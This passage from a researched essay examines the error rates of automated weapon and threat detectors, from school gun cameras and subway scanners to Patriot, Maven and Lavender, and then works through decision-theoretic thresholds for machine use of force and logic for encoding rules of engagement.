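When *b* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber true ones in the denominator. By contrast, at a checkpoint where one person in ten carries a gun, the same detector would raise 95,000 true alarms and only 90 false ones per million people.

The example also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for rare threats. The detector correctly classifies 99.99% of the people it scans, but a system that never raised an alarm would correctly classify 99.9998% of them while missing every threat.

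Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other, as it does for human players in the shooter game. If the scores for guns and for harmless objects each follow a bell curve, the usual assumption in signal detection theory, the same detector could run at any of these settings:

| Cut-off | Guns found | False alarms per million people | Share of alarms that are real, if two people are armed |
|---|---|---|---|
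| Low | 99% | about 1,200 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 100 | 1.9% |
| High | 73% | 1 | 59% |

Real scores seldom follow a bell curve this closely at the extremes, so the figures are only a guide. Even at the high setting, the detector misses more than a quarter of the guns and four alarms in ten are false. Which row is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers, because making a guard glance at a screen is much less serious than firing a shot.

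### School cameras

In 2023 the school system of Baltimore County, Maryland, began using gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company that had promised a "near-instant response at the first sight of a gun". That claim is about speed, and a buyer can't use it to estimate how often the software misses guns or raises false alarms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reported over 7,000 connected cameras.

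With that many cameras, it matters whether an error rate is per person or per image. If the software examined one image a second from each camera over an eight-hour day, it would process about 200 million images. A false-flag rate of one in 10,000 images would then produce about 20,000 false flags a day.

People therefore filter what the software flags. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports figures from an investigation of the system by Maryland's inspector general for education. Omnilert's monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the flagged objects. Of the alerts the company forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to police. So out of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four led to a police call.

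A lawsuit against the company overstates the second figure by claiming that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. A correct detection of a school police officer's own pistol presumably wouldn't need a call to police either. But even if none of these alerts count as false positives, real threats were a very small share of the total, as the base rate predicts.

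One of those alerts, on 20 October 2025, was about Taki Allen, a Kenwood High School student who was eating Doritos with friends after football practice. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. If forwarded alerts commonly had similar scores and the scores were calibrated, most would have involved guns.

The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, published the inspector general's explanation. The software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item "that extended slightly beyond the fingers" near his hip. A company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag.

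Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it on at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had decided there was no threat and cancelled the alert. The principal, who had received the alert but hadn't noticed the cancellation, called the school's police officer at 7:17. That officer called the local precinct, and at 7:23 the first patrol officer arrived to deal with a "suspicious person with a weapon". The students say police drew their guns, ordered four of them to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them.

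People corrected the machine's mistake within two minutes, but the correction was not passed on, so armed officers still responded. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general found that anyone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message. Nobody could produce attendance logs to show which staff had been trained. The patrol officers arrived expecting a weapon, like the officers in Taylor's dispatch experiment who had heard a false report of one.

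The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, moving staff from text messages to the company's app, and training twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, which is fair as far as the design goes, since the software only flags threats and leaves the decisions to people. In November 2026 the four students sued the company, the county, and school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says on its page *Omnilert* that they want a court to stop the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists another alert in the county in 2025, at Parkville High School. Students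 had to relocate, and police found no threat.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general rejected this explanation for the software because it analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because a detector with no information about race can still make more mistakes with dark hands or in schools with older cameras. The only way to find out is to compare false-alarm rates between groups of students.

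Omnilert also faces a lawsuit alleging that its software missed a gun. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. An injured student alleges that the software was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began, and that the company hadn't adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. No court has ruled on these claims. Misses are much harder to count than false alarms because an undetected gun usually leaves no record unless someone fires it.

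### Walk-through scanners

New York City tested Evolv's walk-through weapons scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. Police released the results after repeated requests from City & State (2024). Over 30 days, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%, and officers recovered 12 knives and no guns.

If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of alarms led to a weapon of any kind. At the same false-alarm rate, scanning a million riders would produce about 43,000 false alarms, more than 400 times as many as the hypothetical camera above.

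Nobody knows whether a gun passed through the scanners, so finding none doesn't prove that they failed, although critics took it as proof. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the four-sentence police statement left out how many riders refused a scan. Someone carrying a gun had an obvious reason to refuse. The trial gave a usable false-positive rate but no information on missed guns.

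The US Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv in November 2024 over its marketing, mostly to schools. Evolv had claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was then stabbed with it. After the school switched to a more sensitive setting, the false-alarm rate rose to about 50%. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about its products' accuracy and let some schools cancel their contracts.

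That school had in effect moved from one row of the table to another. A vendor can truthfully advertise few false alarms at one setting and few misses at another, but customers are misled if they assume the machine achieves both at the same setting.

### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot sensors detect loud bangs and locate them by comparing when the sound reached several microphones. They use software to distinguish gunfire from fireworks and backfiring cars. With ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, a person at the company also listens to the recording before police get an alert.

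The company that makes ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, has advertised 97% accuracy. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found that police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings. They judged 47 (5%) unfounded and couldn't establish what had happened in the other 771 (82%). Chicago's inspector general counted 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them.

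The company's and the auditors' figures may both be correct. The company counts only the mistakes that police customers report to it, so an alert counts as accurate if officers find nothing and don't complain. The auditors counted only shootings with physical evidence or witnesses, so they could have missed a person who fired into the air and left before anyone arrived. Based on the New York numbers, the share of false alerts could be anywhere from 5% to 87%. A tighter estimate would need sounds with known causes, such as test shots and fireworks set off at recorded times.

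The problem for officers is that they don't know whether an alert is right. They arrive expecting gunfire, in a place where most people they meet have done nothing, and they seldom learn afterwards whether the alert was correct.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot that killed a US Navy pilot on 2 April 2003 was the second to shoot down a friendly jet in that war. On 23 March another battery had destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted a stored profile. That profile covered such missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq might have had. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly didn't reach the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide,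 and their training had focused more on recognizing threats than false alarms.

A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar after his instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt.

Patriot's error rate depends on the denominator. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. With the two jets included, 2 of 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, and the board estimated that units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation tiny.

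The same base-rate calculation applies to missiles as to guns. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so every jet a Patriot detected was friendly, and any decision to fire at one would be a mistake. A profile that performed well in a test with equal numbers of jets and missiles could still lead to repeated attacks on friendly jets in those conditions. The board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot's largely automatic operating mode.

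Broad criteria for classifying an object as a missile would do little harm over open water, where Phalanx works, but the Patriot crews were using such criteria where many friendly aircraft were flying.

### Project Maven and unfamiliar conditions

Finding a vehicle in an aerial image, as Project Maven's software does, is harder than matching a radar track. In February 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known figures on Maven's accuracy, which come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow.

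These figures are nearly three years old and image recognition has improved, so they are a poor guide to what Maven can do today. They also give only the share of tanks that Maven found, and not how many tractors and lorries it labelled as tanks, which is the error that most endangers the people in those vehicles. An officer in the corps told Bloomberg that he could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The faster rate leaves 45 seconds per target, which is little time to catch the machine's mistakes.

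The drop in performance in snow is an example of what engineers call brittleness. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe brittleness as a rapid decline in performance outside the conditions a model was trained on, including changes that a person would consider irrelevant. They warn that developers can make brittleness worse by repeatedly tuning a system for one test setting. A weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe could perform badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them.

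A detector's confidence scores may stay high when it is given images unlike those it learned from. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment with a program that had learned to find a single missile launcher-type target seen at a slant. Given images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, though its scores implied it would be right 90% of the time. Simpson called it "confidently wrong". A commander who had set a minimum score of 85% for accepting detections would have accepted most of its mistakes.

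Vendors' demonstrations can hide a detector's errors, though they occasionally expose them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video presentation in which a sensor company executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

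A supplier can also reach a required accuracy figure by choosing the data. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes two hypothetical cases of radar that detects small drones. In the first, a start-up trains and tests its model only on fixed-wing drones without saying so, and the radar then misses a drone with rotors. In the second, an army demands at least 85% accuracy, the manufacturer meets that figure using data from clear, dry days, and a hailstorm later triggers the system at the wrong moment.

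Both cases are invented, so they show how a number can mislead but not how often it does. The proposed remedy is for suppliers to register their test designs in advance, including the data they will use, so that buyers can see what a percentage covers. That seems sensible, and it takes little effort compared with the alternative. In the second case, the army asked to see the test design only after it had bought the radar, and the manufacturer refused, citing trade secrets.

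### Newer models and consistent answers

General-purpose AI models now recognize far more than the detectors in these cases. An engineer might use one to check each alarm, in the hope that it could tell a snack bag from a pistol by looking at the whole scene. Two tests published in November 2026 bear on how reliable such a check would be.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model got credit only for answering correctly every time across repeated attempts and related variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of them scored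 80.5%.

Much of that drop comes from requiring every attempt to succeed. Four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A camera system makes far more attempts, since a person crossing a schoolyard may appear in hundreds of frames, and a single misclassified frame can raise an alarm. The errors aren't independent, because the same hand at the same angle tends to be misclassified repeatedly. The total risk therefore grows more slowly than the sum of the per-frame risks suggests, but averaging over more frames also removes fewer of the errors.

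Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the exam. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 questions on visual tasks that are easy for people, from reading text in images to tracking objects.

Neither test included guns, and both concentrate on cases that are unexpectedly hard for models. Kelly and colleagues kept questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising. The error rates are therefore probably higher than the same models would produce on ordinary photographs. But a system authorized to use force will meet odd cases as well as ordinary ones, and a single-try score of 97% doesn't measure how consistently it will handle the same odd case.

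### Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, an Israeli military system, to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They said the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had reportedly marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90% belonged to one of the groups. The army then approved wide use of the list. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

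The Israeli army denies using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It says the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Simmons-Edler and colleagues nevertheless list Lavender among deployed AI systems. The army gives no error rate of its own, so the 10% figure rests on anonymous testimony about an internal check that no outsider has seen.

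Taken at face value, the 10% figure means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong to the groups. Like the 8.1% in Philadelphia, it is a share of the people singled out, not a false-positive rate. The false-positive rate, which is the share of everyone outside the groups who were wrongly listed, would be below 0.2%. Quoted alone, that lower figure would make the system sound very safe, but the 10% was the relevant figure for someone on the list.

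Even the 90% figure measured only membership, not whether an attack was lawful. Under the ICRC's test of a continuous combat role, the software could correctly identify a clerk or a driver as a member even though attacking that person would be unlawful. One of Abraham's sources said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on how officers defined a Hamas operative. When they defined the term broadly, the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

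## How sure a machine must be before it uses force

Someone has to choose the rating above which a system like Lavender marks a person as a militant, and any machine that fires on its own needs a similar cut-off. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to set this cut-off once someone has decided how bad each kind of mistake is. Most legal writing on this method concerns criminal trials, where a judge or jury must be sure enough of guilt to punish.

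### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the person in view is a real threat, *W* the cost of attacking someone who is not, and *M* the cost of missing someone who is. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An attack is then a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

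(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same figure for a court that considers convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) gets about 0.91 from a ratio of ten to one, which recalls the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

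The ratio of missed threats to wrongful attacks depends on how clear the cases are as well as on the threshold, so a threshold of 0.9 does not necessarily produce nine missed threats for every wrongful attack. Suppose a machine with that threshold correctly gives each of 1,000 people a 95% chance of being a threat. It attacks them all, about 50 of the attacks are wrongful, and it misses no threats. If the chance is 85% for each, it attacks nobody and misses about 850 threats.

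The assumption that correct decisions do no harm fits trials better than shootings. Günther defends it by arguing that a deserved punishment does no injustice. But an officer who correctly shoots an attacker has still killed someone, who might have given up a minute later. If a correct attack does harm *K*, the threshold becomes *W* / (*W* + *M* − *K*). With *W* = 9, *M* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, it rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. Once *K* is as large as *M*, no degree of certainty is enough. Police law similarly requires force to be proportionate to the danger, even when the danger is certain. The law of war gives much less weight to an enemy soldier's life.

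### When only the machine is in danger

An officer who waits to see what a man is pulling from his pocket may die. If a robot takes the officer's place and nobody else is at risk, waiting can lose only the robot, so *M* is its price and the threshold for using force rises steeply. In the table below, a wrongful killing counts as nine and the death of an officer as one.

| What a missed threat would cost | Ratio of *W* to *M* | Threshold |
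|---|---|---|
| An officer's life | 9 to 1 | 0.9 |
| An injury a tenth as bad as a death | 90 to 1 | 0.989 |
| A robot worth a thousandth of a life | 9,000 to 1 | 0.9999 |

Even the last row is too permissive for lethal force, because it leaves out the value of the attacker's life. That life is worth more than the robot, so *K* exceeds *M* and the machine should never kill to save itself. *Garner* supports the same conclusion, since it allows deadly force only against a threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. A man smashing a police robot with a hammer poses no such threat, even if the robot is certain that he is attacking it.

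This removes much of the reasoning behind human rules on force. Asaro (2016) writes in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* that the state authorizes police to use violence to protect people from an immediate threat, and that the person most often under threat is the officer. After the Dallas killing, the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, wrote that the choice of weapon does not necessarily change the constitutional test. That is correct, but the test's result can change because courts consider danger to the officer. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article, raises the question of how robots should affect findings of reasonable force.

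A robot can also wait and look again, a third option that the formula omits. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, lists this first among his reasons that machines could behave better than soldiers. They need not "shoot first" when identification is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice them. Welinder, in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*, similarly expects robots to make some threats to police less immediate. Neither benefit is guaranteed, because an army that owns a few expensive robots may program them to protect themselves.

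The advantage disappears when the machine is protecting people. If it guards a convoy or faces a gunman with a hostage, missing a threat again gets people killed, and waiting may too. Phalanx protects a ship's crew, so the crew cannot simply accept a hit. In war, the change also matters little for attacks based on the target's status. It matters most under orders based on the target's conduct, like the later Iraq card.

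Operators who face less danger may also use force more often. After Dallas, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, warned that low risk to police could make using force through robots routine, but acknowledged that officers in danger can panic and overreact. Both effects could occur together. If robots halved the error rate per encounter but police sent them into three times as many encounters, wrongful uses of force would rise by half.

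### What a score of 0.9 has to mean

The formula needs a probability, but a detector supplies a score that may not be one. According to *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the minimum-cost rule works if the designer knows the true probabilities or can trust the ones the classifier gives. The computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001) pointed out that in many applications both the costs and the probabilities are unknown and need estimating.

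If a detector is calibrated on pictures half of which contain guns, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a gun is present. On a street where one person in 1,000 is visibly armed, the starting odds fall from 1:1 to 1:999, and the same score means odds of 9:999, a probability of slightly under 1%. To be 90% sure on that street, the operator would need a score of about 0.9999. This assumes that guns, and harmless objects such as phones, look the same on the street as in the pictures, which may not be true.

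A detector can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident in some conditions. If detections scored 0.9 are right 99% of the time in daylight and 81% at dusk, and half come from each, they are right 90% of the time overall, which matches the score. But a guard working at dusk would be wrong 19% of the time, nearly twice the 10% that the score implies.

Accuracy is an average over a test, but how certain one should be that a particular alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, which for a weapons scanner is the share of people scanned who are armed. Writers on autonomous weapons sometimes confuse accuracy with certainty. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* reports that PatScan, a commercial security scanner, identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* describes it as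 recognizing certain weapons with nearly 95% "certainty".

Adding sensors raises certainty only if they can fail separately. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two cameras pointed at the same spot will both record a man who merely resembles the defendant if he walks past. Starting from even odds, two independent detections that each multiply the odds by nine would raise them to 81 to 1, but two detections with the same flaw would raise them only to nine to one.

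People also mistake related reports for independent evidence. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that "every input I had pointed in the same direction". He authorized fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The reports may not have been independent, because soldiers who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to see one.

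A score can also be correct without showing that a target is military. Software could correctly give a 99% probability that an object is a fuel canister, for example, without any evidence that the fuel is for an army. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Russian drones flying beyond their operators' control attacked Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. Their software had learned to find fuel canisters and had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

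The threshold therefore has to apply to the legal conclusion. Suppose a detector is 95% sure that a man is holding a gun, and 60% of people holding guns in that situation are threatening someone. The probability of a threat is then 57%, which is below the 90% threshold even though the gun detection passes it.

### Who sets the costs

Decision theory doesn't determine how bad each kind of error is, so Günther adds a theory of just punishment. In his illustration, every three years in prison adds one unit of severity, so a 30-year sentence gives the ratio of ten to one. Someone who valued deterrence more would choose different numbers and reach a different threshold.

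Anyone who sets a weapon's threshold also decides how bad a wrongful killing is relative to a missed threat, because *W* / *M* equals the threshold divided by one minus the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrongful killing is four times as bad as a missed threat, and 0.99 implies that it is 99 times as bad. An engineer who chooses 0.8 because it gave good results in trials has made a judgement about the value of lives, perhaps without noticing. Legislators and commanders have a better claim to make that judgement, and the public can hold them accountable for it.

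The law already rules out some thresholds, such as the one-third threshold that the scoring in the shooter game rewarded. Any threshold below one half is hard to reconcile with the treaty rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

"Reasonable certainty", the military standard for identifying a target, could in principle be expressed as a probability. Courts have resisted putting numbers on their own standards. In 1988 a US appeals court declined to define reasonable doubt, reasoning that jurors "know what is reasonable" and that definitions only cause confusion. Scholars have proposed figures such as 0.95 for criminal guilt and 0.75 to 0.8 for the intermediate standard of "clear and convincing evidence". The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that numbers would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical and forget its humanizing function.

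That objection hardly applies to a machine, which is already mechanical and cannot apply an undefined phrase. A better objection is that no single number suits every target, because the consequences differ. Commanders could answer it by setting a figure for each mission and stating what it measures and where testers checked it. Very high figures are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack decision in 10,000 is wrong, testers would need about 30,000 independent decisions without an error. Where the threshold is that high, as when only the robot is in danger, a ban on lethal force is easier to check than a number.

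### The case for a human benchmark

Another approach is to require the machine to do at least as well as a person, without setting a numerical threshold. Arkin does not expect perfect machines but is convinced that they can behave more ethically than soldiers. In support, Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or unnecessarily destroying their property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

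A machine without anger would presumably avoid such abuse, but it could still mistake a farmer for a fighter, and the survey measured misconduct rather than misidentification. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants as an unsolved problem.

Soldiers sometimes misidentify targets, and friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles that American forces lost in the 1991 Gulf War. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy tend to classify an unknown vehicle as hostile. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Trabucco and Heller found in about 2022 that nobody had systematically compared soldiers with machines. They proposed splitting each legal duty into tasks, measuring how well soldiers and machines perform each task, estimating how much both could improve, and identifying which tasks each does better.

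*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares an autonomous drone with a bomb rather than with a soldier. In its example, an enemy command centre contains five to ten civilians, and the attack is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone inside. The drone recognizes uniforms well but sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so it would probably kill three to five of the civilians. The article concludes that choosing the bomb would be illegal on those figures.

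The arithmetic is sound, but the example compares only two weapons, and a machine that is better than a bomb may still be worse than other available means. If a soldier watching through the drone's camera could recognize a mop, the duty to minimize civilian harm would favour keeping the soldier involved.

Critics and defenders of autonomous weapons agree about some settings. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. Ramos accepts that such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. The dispute is mainly about people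 on the ground, and the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target them.

### Giving people and machines the same task

Recognizing objects should be what the machine does best. Trabucco and Heller imagine a civilian truck in an area with enemy forces. The attacker must recognize that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies instead of ammunition. A good detector might manage the first three, but the fourth may depend on what is under a tarpaulin, which neither a soldier nor a camera can see through.

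Heller accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealized soldier who is rested, calm and rational. The criticism is fair, but Heller also idealizes the machine. Heller's evidence includes a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Heller compares results like these with research on soldiers who are hot, frightened and short of sleep. A fair test would put soldiers and machines in the same battlefield conditions. Soldiers did better than Project Maven in the closest available comparison, a dated US Army one on tanks.

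Arkin and Heller also expect that machines won't misread a scene because of prior expectations. Yet Arkin wants them to combine intelligence from many sources, and a system that does this properly will raise its estimate of a threat when it receives reports of an attack. In Kunar, where soldiers thought girls cutting grass were insurgents, a week of real attacks had led everyone to expect more. A machine given the same reports would have started with a similarly high estimate of the threat. It might have recognized the sickles better, but being a machine doesn't guarantee that.

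Heller has the better legal argument about surrender. Sparrow maintains that the signs of surrender vary between countries and units, so recognizing it is "fundamentally a question of recognizing an intention". Heller replies, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* does, that the law only requires recognizing signs, and adds that a soldier who raises a white flag is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. A movement, such as reaching for a rifle, usually reveals a false surrender, and a machine could watch for it longer than a soldier could. Heller's reply does not answer Sparrow's point about unfamiliar signs. Researchers could test that point by showing soldiers and software the same films, including surrenders that no manual describes, and counting the errors of each.

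Heller concedes the most on judging intent. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If she shouts "put your toys down" in a language the soldier doesn't speak, Heller expects a machine that can translate to do better. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing useful, Heller has "no question" that a person would be better at recognizing play. But if that person is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die, Heller expects a serious mistake. That prediction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on soldiers or machines. Heller was writing in 2023, and newer models handle everyday scenes far better, though less consistently than their best scores suggest.

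Ramos considers the gap permanent. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to decide which. Computers compare pixels with learned patterns, so in Ramos's phrase, "AI computes; it does not judge." The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* makes the narrower, testable claim that present systems cannot accurately interpret intent. Ramos's argument describes how a machine reaches its answer, not how often that answer is wrong, and the case he knows best is one in which human judgement failed.

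Ramos's proposal is stronger than his theory. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. A proper comparison would therefore include a third option, a soldier helped by the machine, which Trabucco and Heller's scheme leaves out.

No list of correct answers exists for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The critic Peter Asaro, whom Heller quotes, argued in 2012 that the values involved are not fixed and that people partly set them as they judge. Heller accepts that machines would struggle here but says soldiers do too. Asaro and Heller could both be right, in which case nobody could show that a machine had matched human performance, because examiners could not tell whether the machine's or the soldiers' decisions were correct.

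No test can settle the argument from human worth either. Sparrow holds that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, and the late UN investigator Christof Heyns thought that a machine could not do justice to the gravity of killing "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Trabucco and Heller answer that banning a more accurate weapon would mean preferring more deaths to fewer. This is a strong answer if the weapon is more accurate, but they have not shown that it is for attacks on people. Heller adds, like Lundgren and Wood, that the machine itself decides nothing. That helps to establish who is responsible, but the objection about human worth remains because the people who program the weapon never see the person it will kill.

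Even a fair comparison with humans would not settle how accurate a machine must be. Courts excuse some mistakes by police and soldiers because the person feared being killed and had only a moment to react. That excuse would not apply to a robot that made the same mistakes at the same rate while protecting only itself.

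## Writing the rules so that a machine can check them

A threshold sets how certain a machine must be before it uses force, but someone must also write down what it must be certain of, in a form a program can evaluate. Engineers have tried several ways of doing this for rules of engagement. The oldest tool is deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions.

### Deontic logic

Ordinary logic deals with what is true. Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951, deals with what someone must, may or must not do. It starts from obligation and defines the other two ideas from it:

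forbidden(*a*) = obligatory(not *a*)

permitted(*a*) = not forbidden(*a*)

Deontic logic represents prohibitions, permissions and obligations, so it can distinguish a soldier who is permitted to fire on a tank from one who is obligated to. According to *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, the laws of war consist of specific rules of these three kinds, which engineers can formalize in this logic.

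The second definition permits anything that the rules do not forbid, so it would let a machine with no rules shoot anyone. A drafter can avoid this by starting with a blanket prohibition on force and then listing the exceptions.

Duties about how to break a rule cause more trouble. Suppose a sentry robot must not fire, but if it does fire, it must fire single aimed shots. Once it fires, it has a duty to fire single aimed shots. In standard deontic logic, a duty to do something implies a duty to do whatever that entails, and firing aimed shots entails firing. The robot therefore has a duty to fire, which contradicts the first rule. The philosopher James Forrester published this puzzle in 1984, using the example of a murderer who ought to murder gently.

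Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, object that approaches based on deontic logic often run into philosophical problems and are hard to scale or deploy. A program that only checks whether a machine may fire now avoids many of these problems, because it needs no duties about how to act when breaking another duty.

### One rule, encoded by hand

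Take a rule close to the later Iraq card: a sentry may fire on anyone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, but not on anyone who is surrendering. For a machine, it becomes three lines, each of which overrides the one before:

1. Do not fire.
2. If the person is committing a hostile act or shows hostile intent, firing is permitted.
3. If the person is surrendering, do not fire.

With *A* for a hostile act, *I* for hostile intent and *S* for surrender, the rule permits firing only if

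(*A* or *I*) and not *S*.

Sensors often cannot determine whether a predicate is true or false, so each predicate needs a third value, "unknown". Under the usual scheme, "or" is true if either part is true and false if both are false. "And" is false if either part is false and true if both are true. Every other combination is unknown, and so is the negation of an unknown value. The sentry may fire only if the whole formula is true.

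| Hostile act | Hostile intent | Surrendering | Formula | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | False | True | Permitted |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown | Blocked |
| True | True | Unknown | Unknown | Blocked |
| True | True | True | False | Blocked |

Three predicates with three values each give 27 possible situations. The formula is true in 5 of them, false in 11 and unknown in 11. A computer can list all 27, and a military lawyer can read them before anyone switches the machine on.

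Reading the list exposes a mistake. Suppose a man is shooting at the sentry post from behind smoke that hides his hands. The hostile act is true, surrender is unknown, and the rule blocks force. But Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects only people who refrain from hostile acts, so whatever he is doing with his hands makes no difference while he keeps shooting. The exception should cover only people who are surrendering and not committing a hostile act:

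(*A* or *I*) and not (*S* and not *A*).

With this small correction, the sentry may fire in 11 situations instead of 5. The correction also makes timing important, because if the software keeps "hostile act" true for a minute after the last shot, the corrected rule permits shooting a man who has since dropped his rifle and put up his hands.

### Gaps, conflicts and hostile intent

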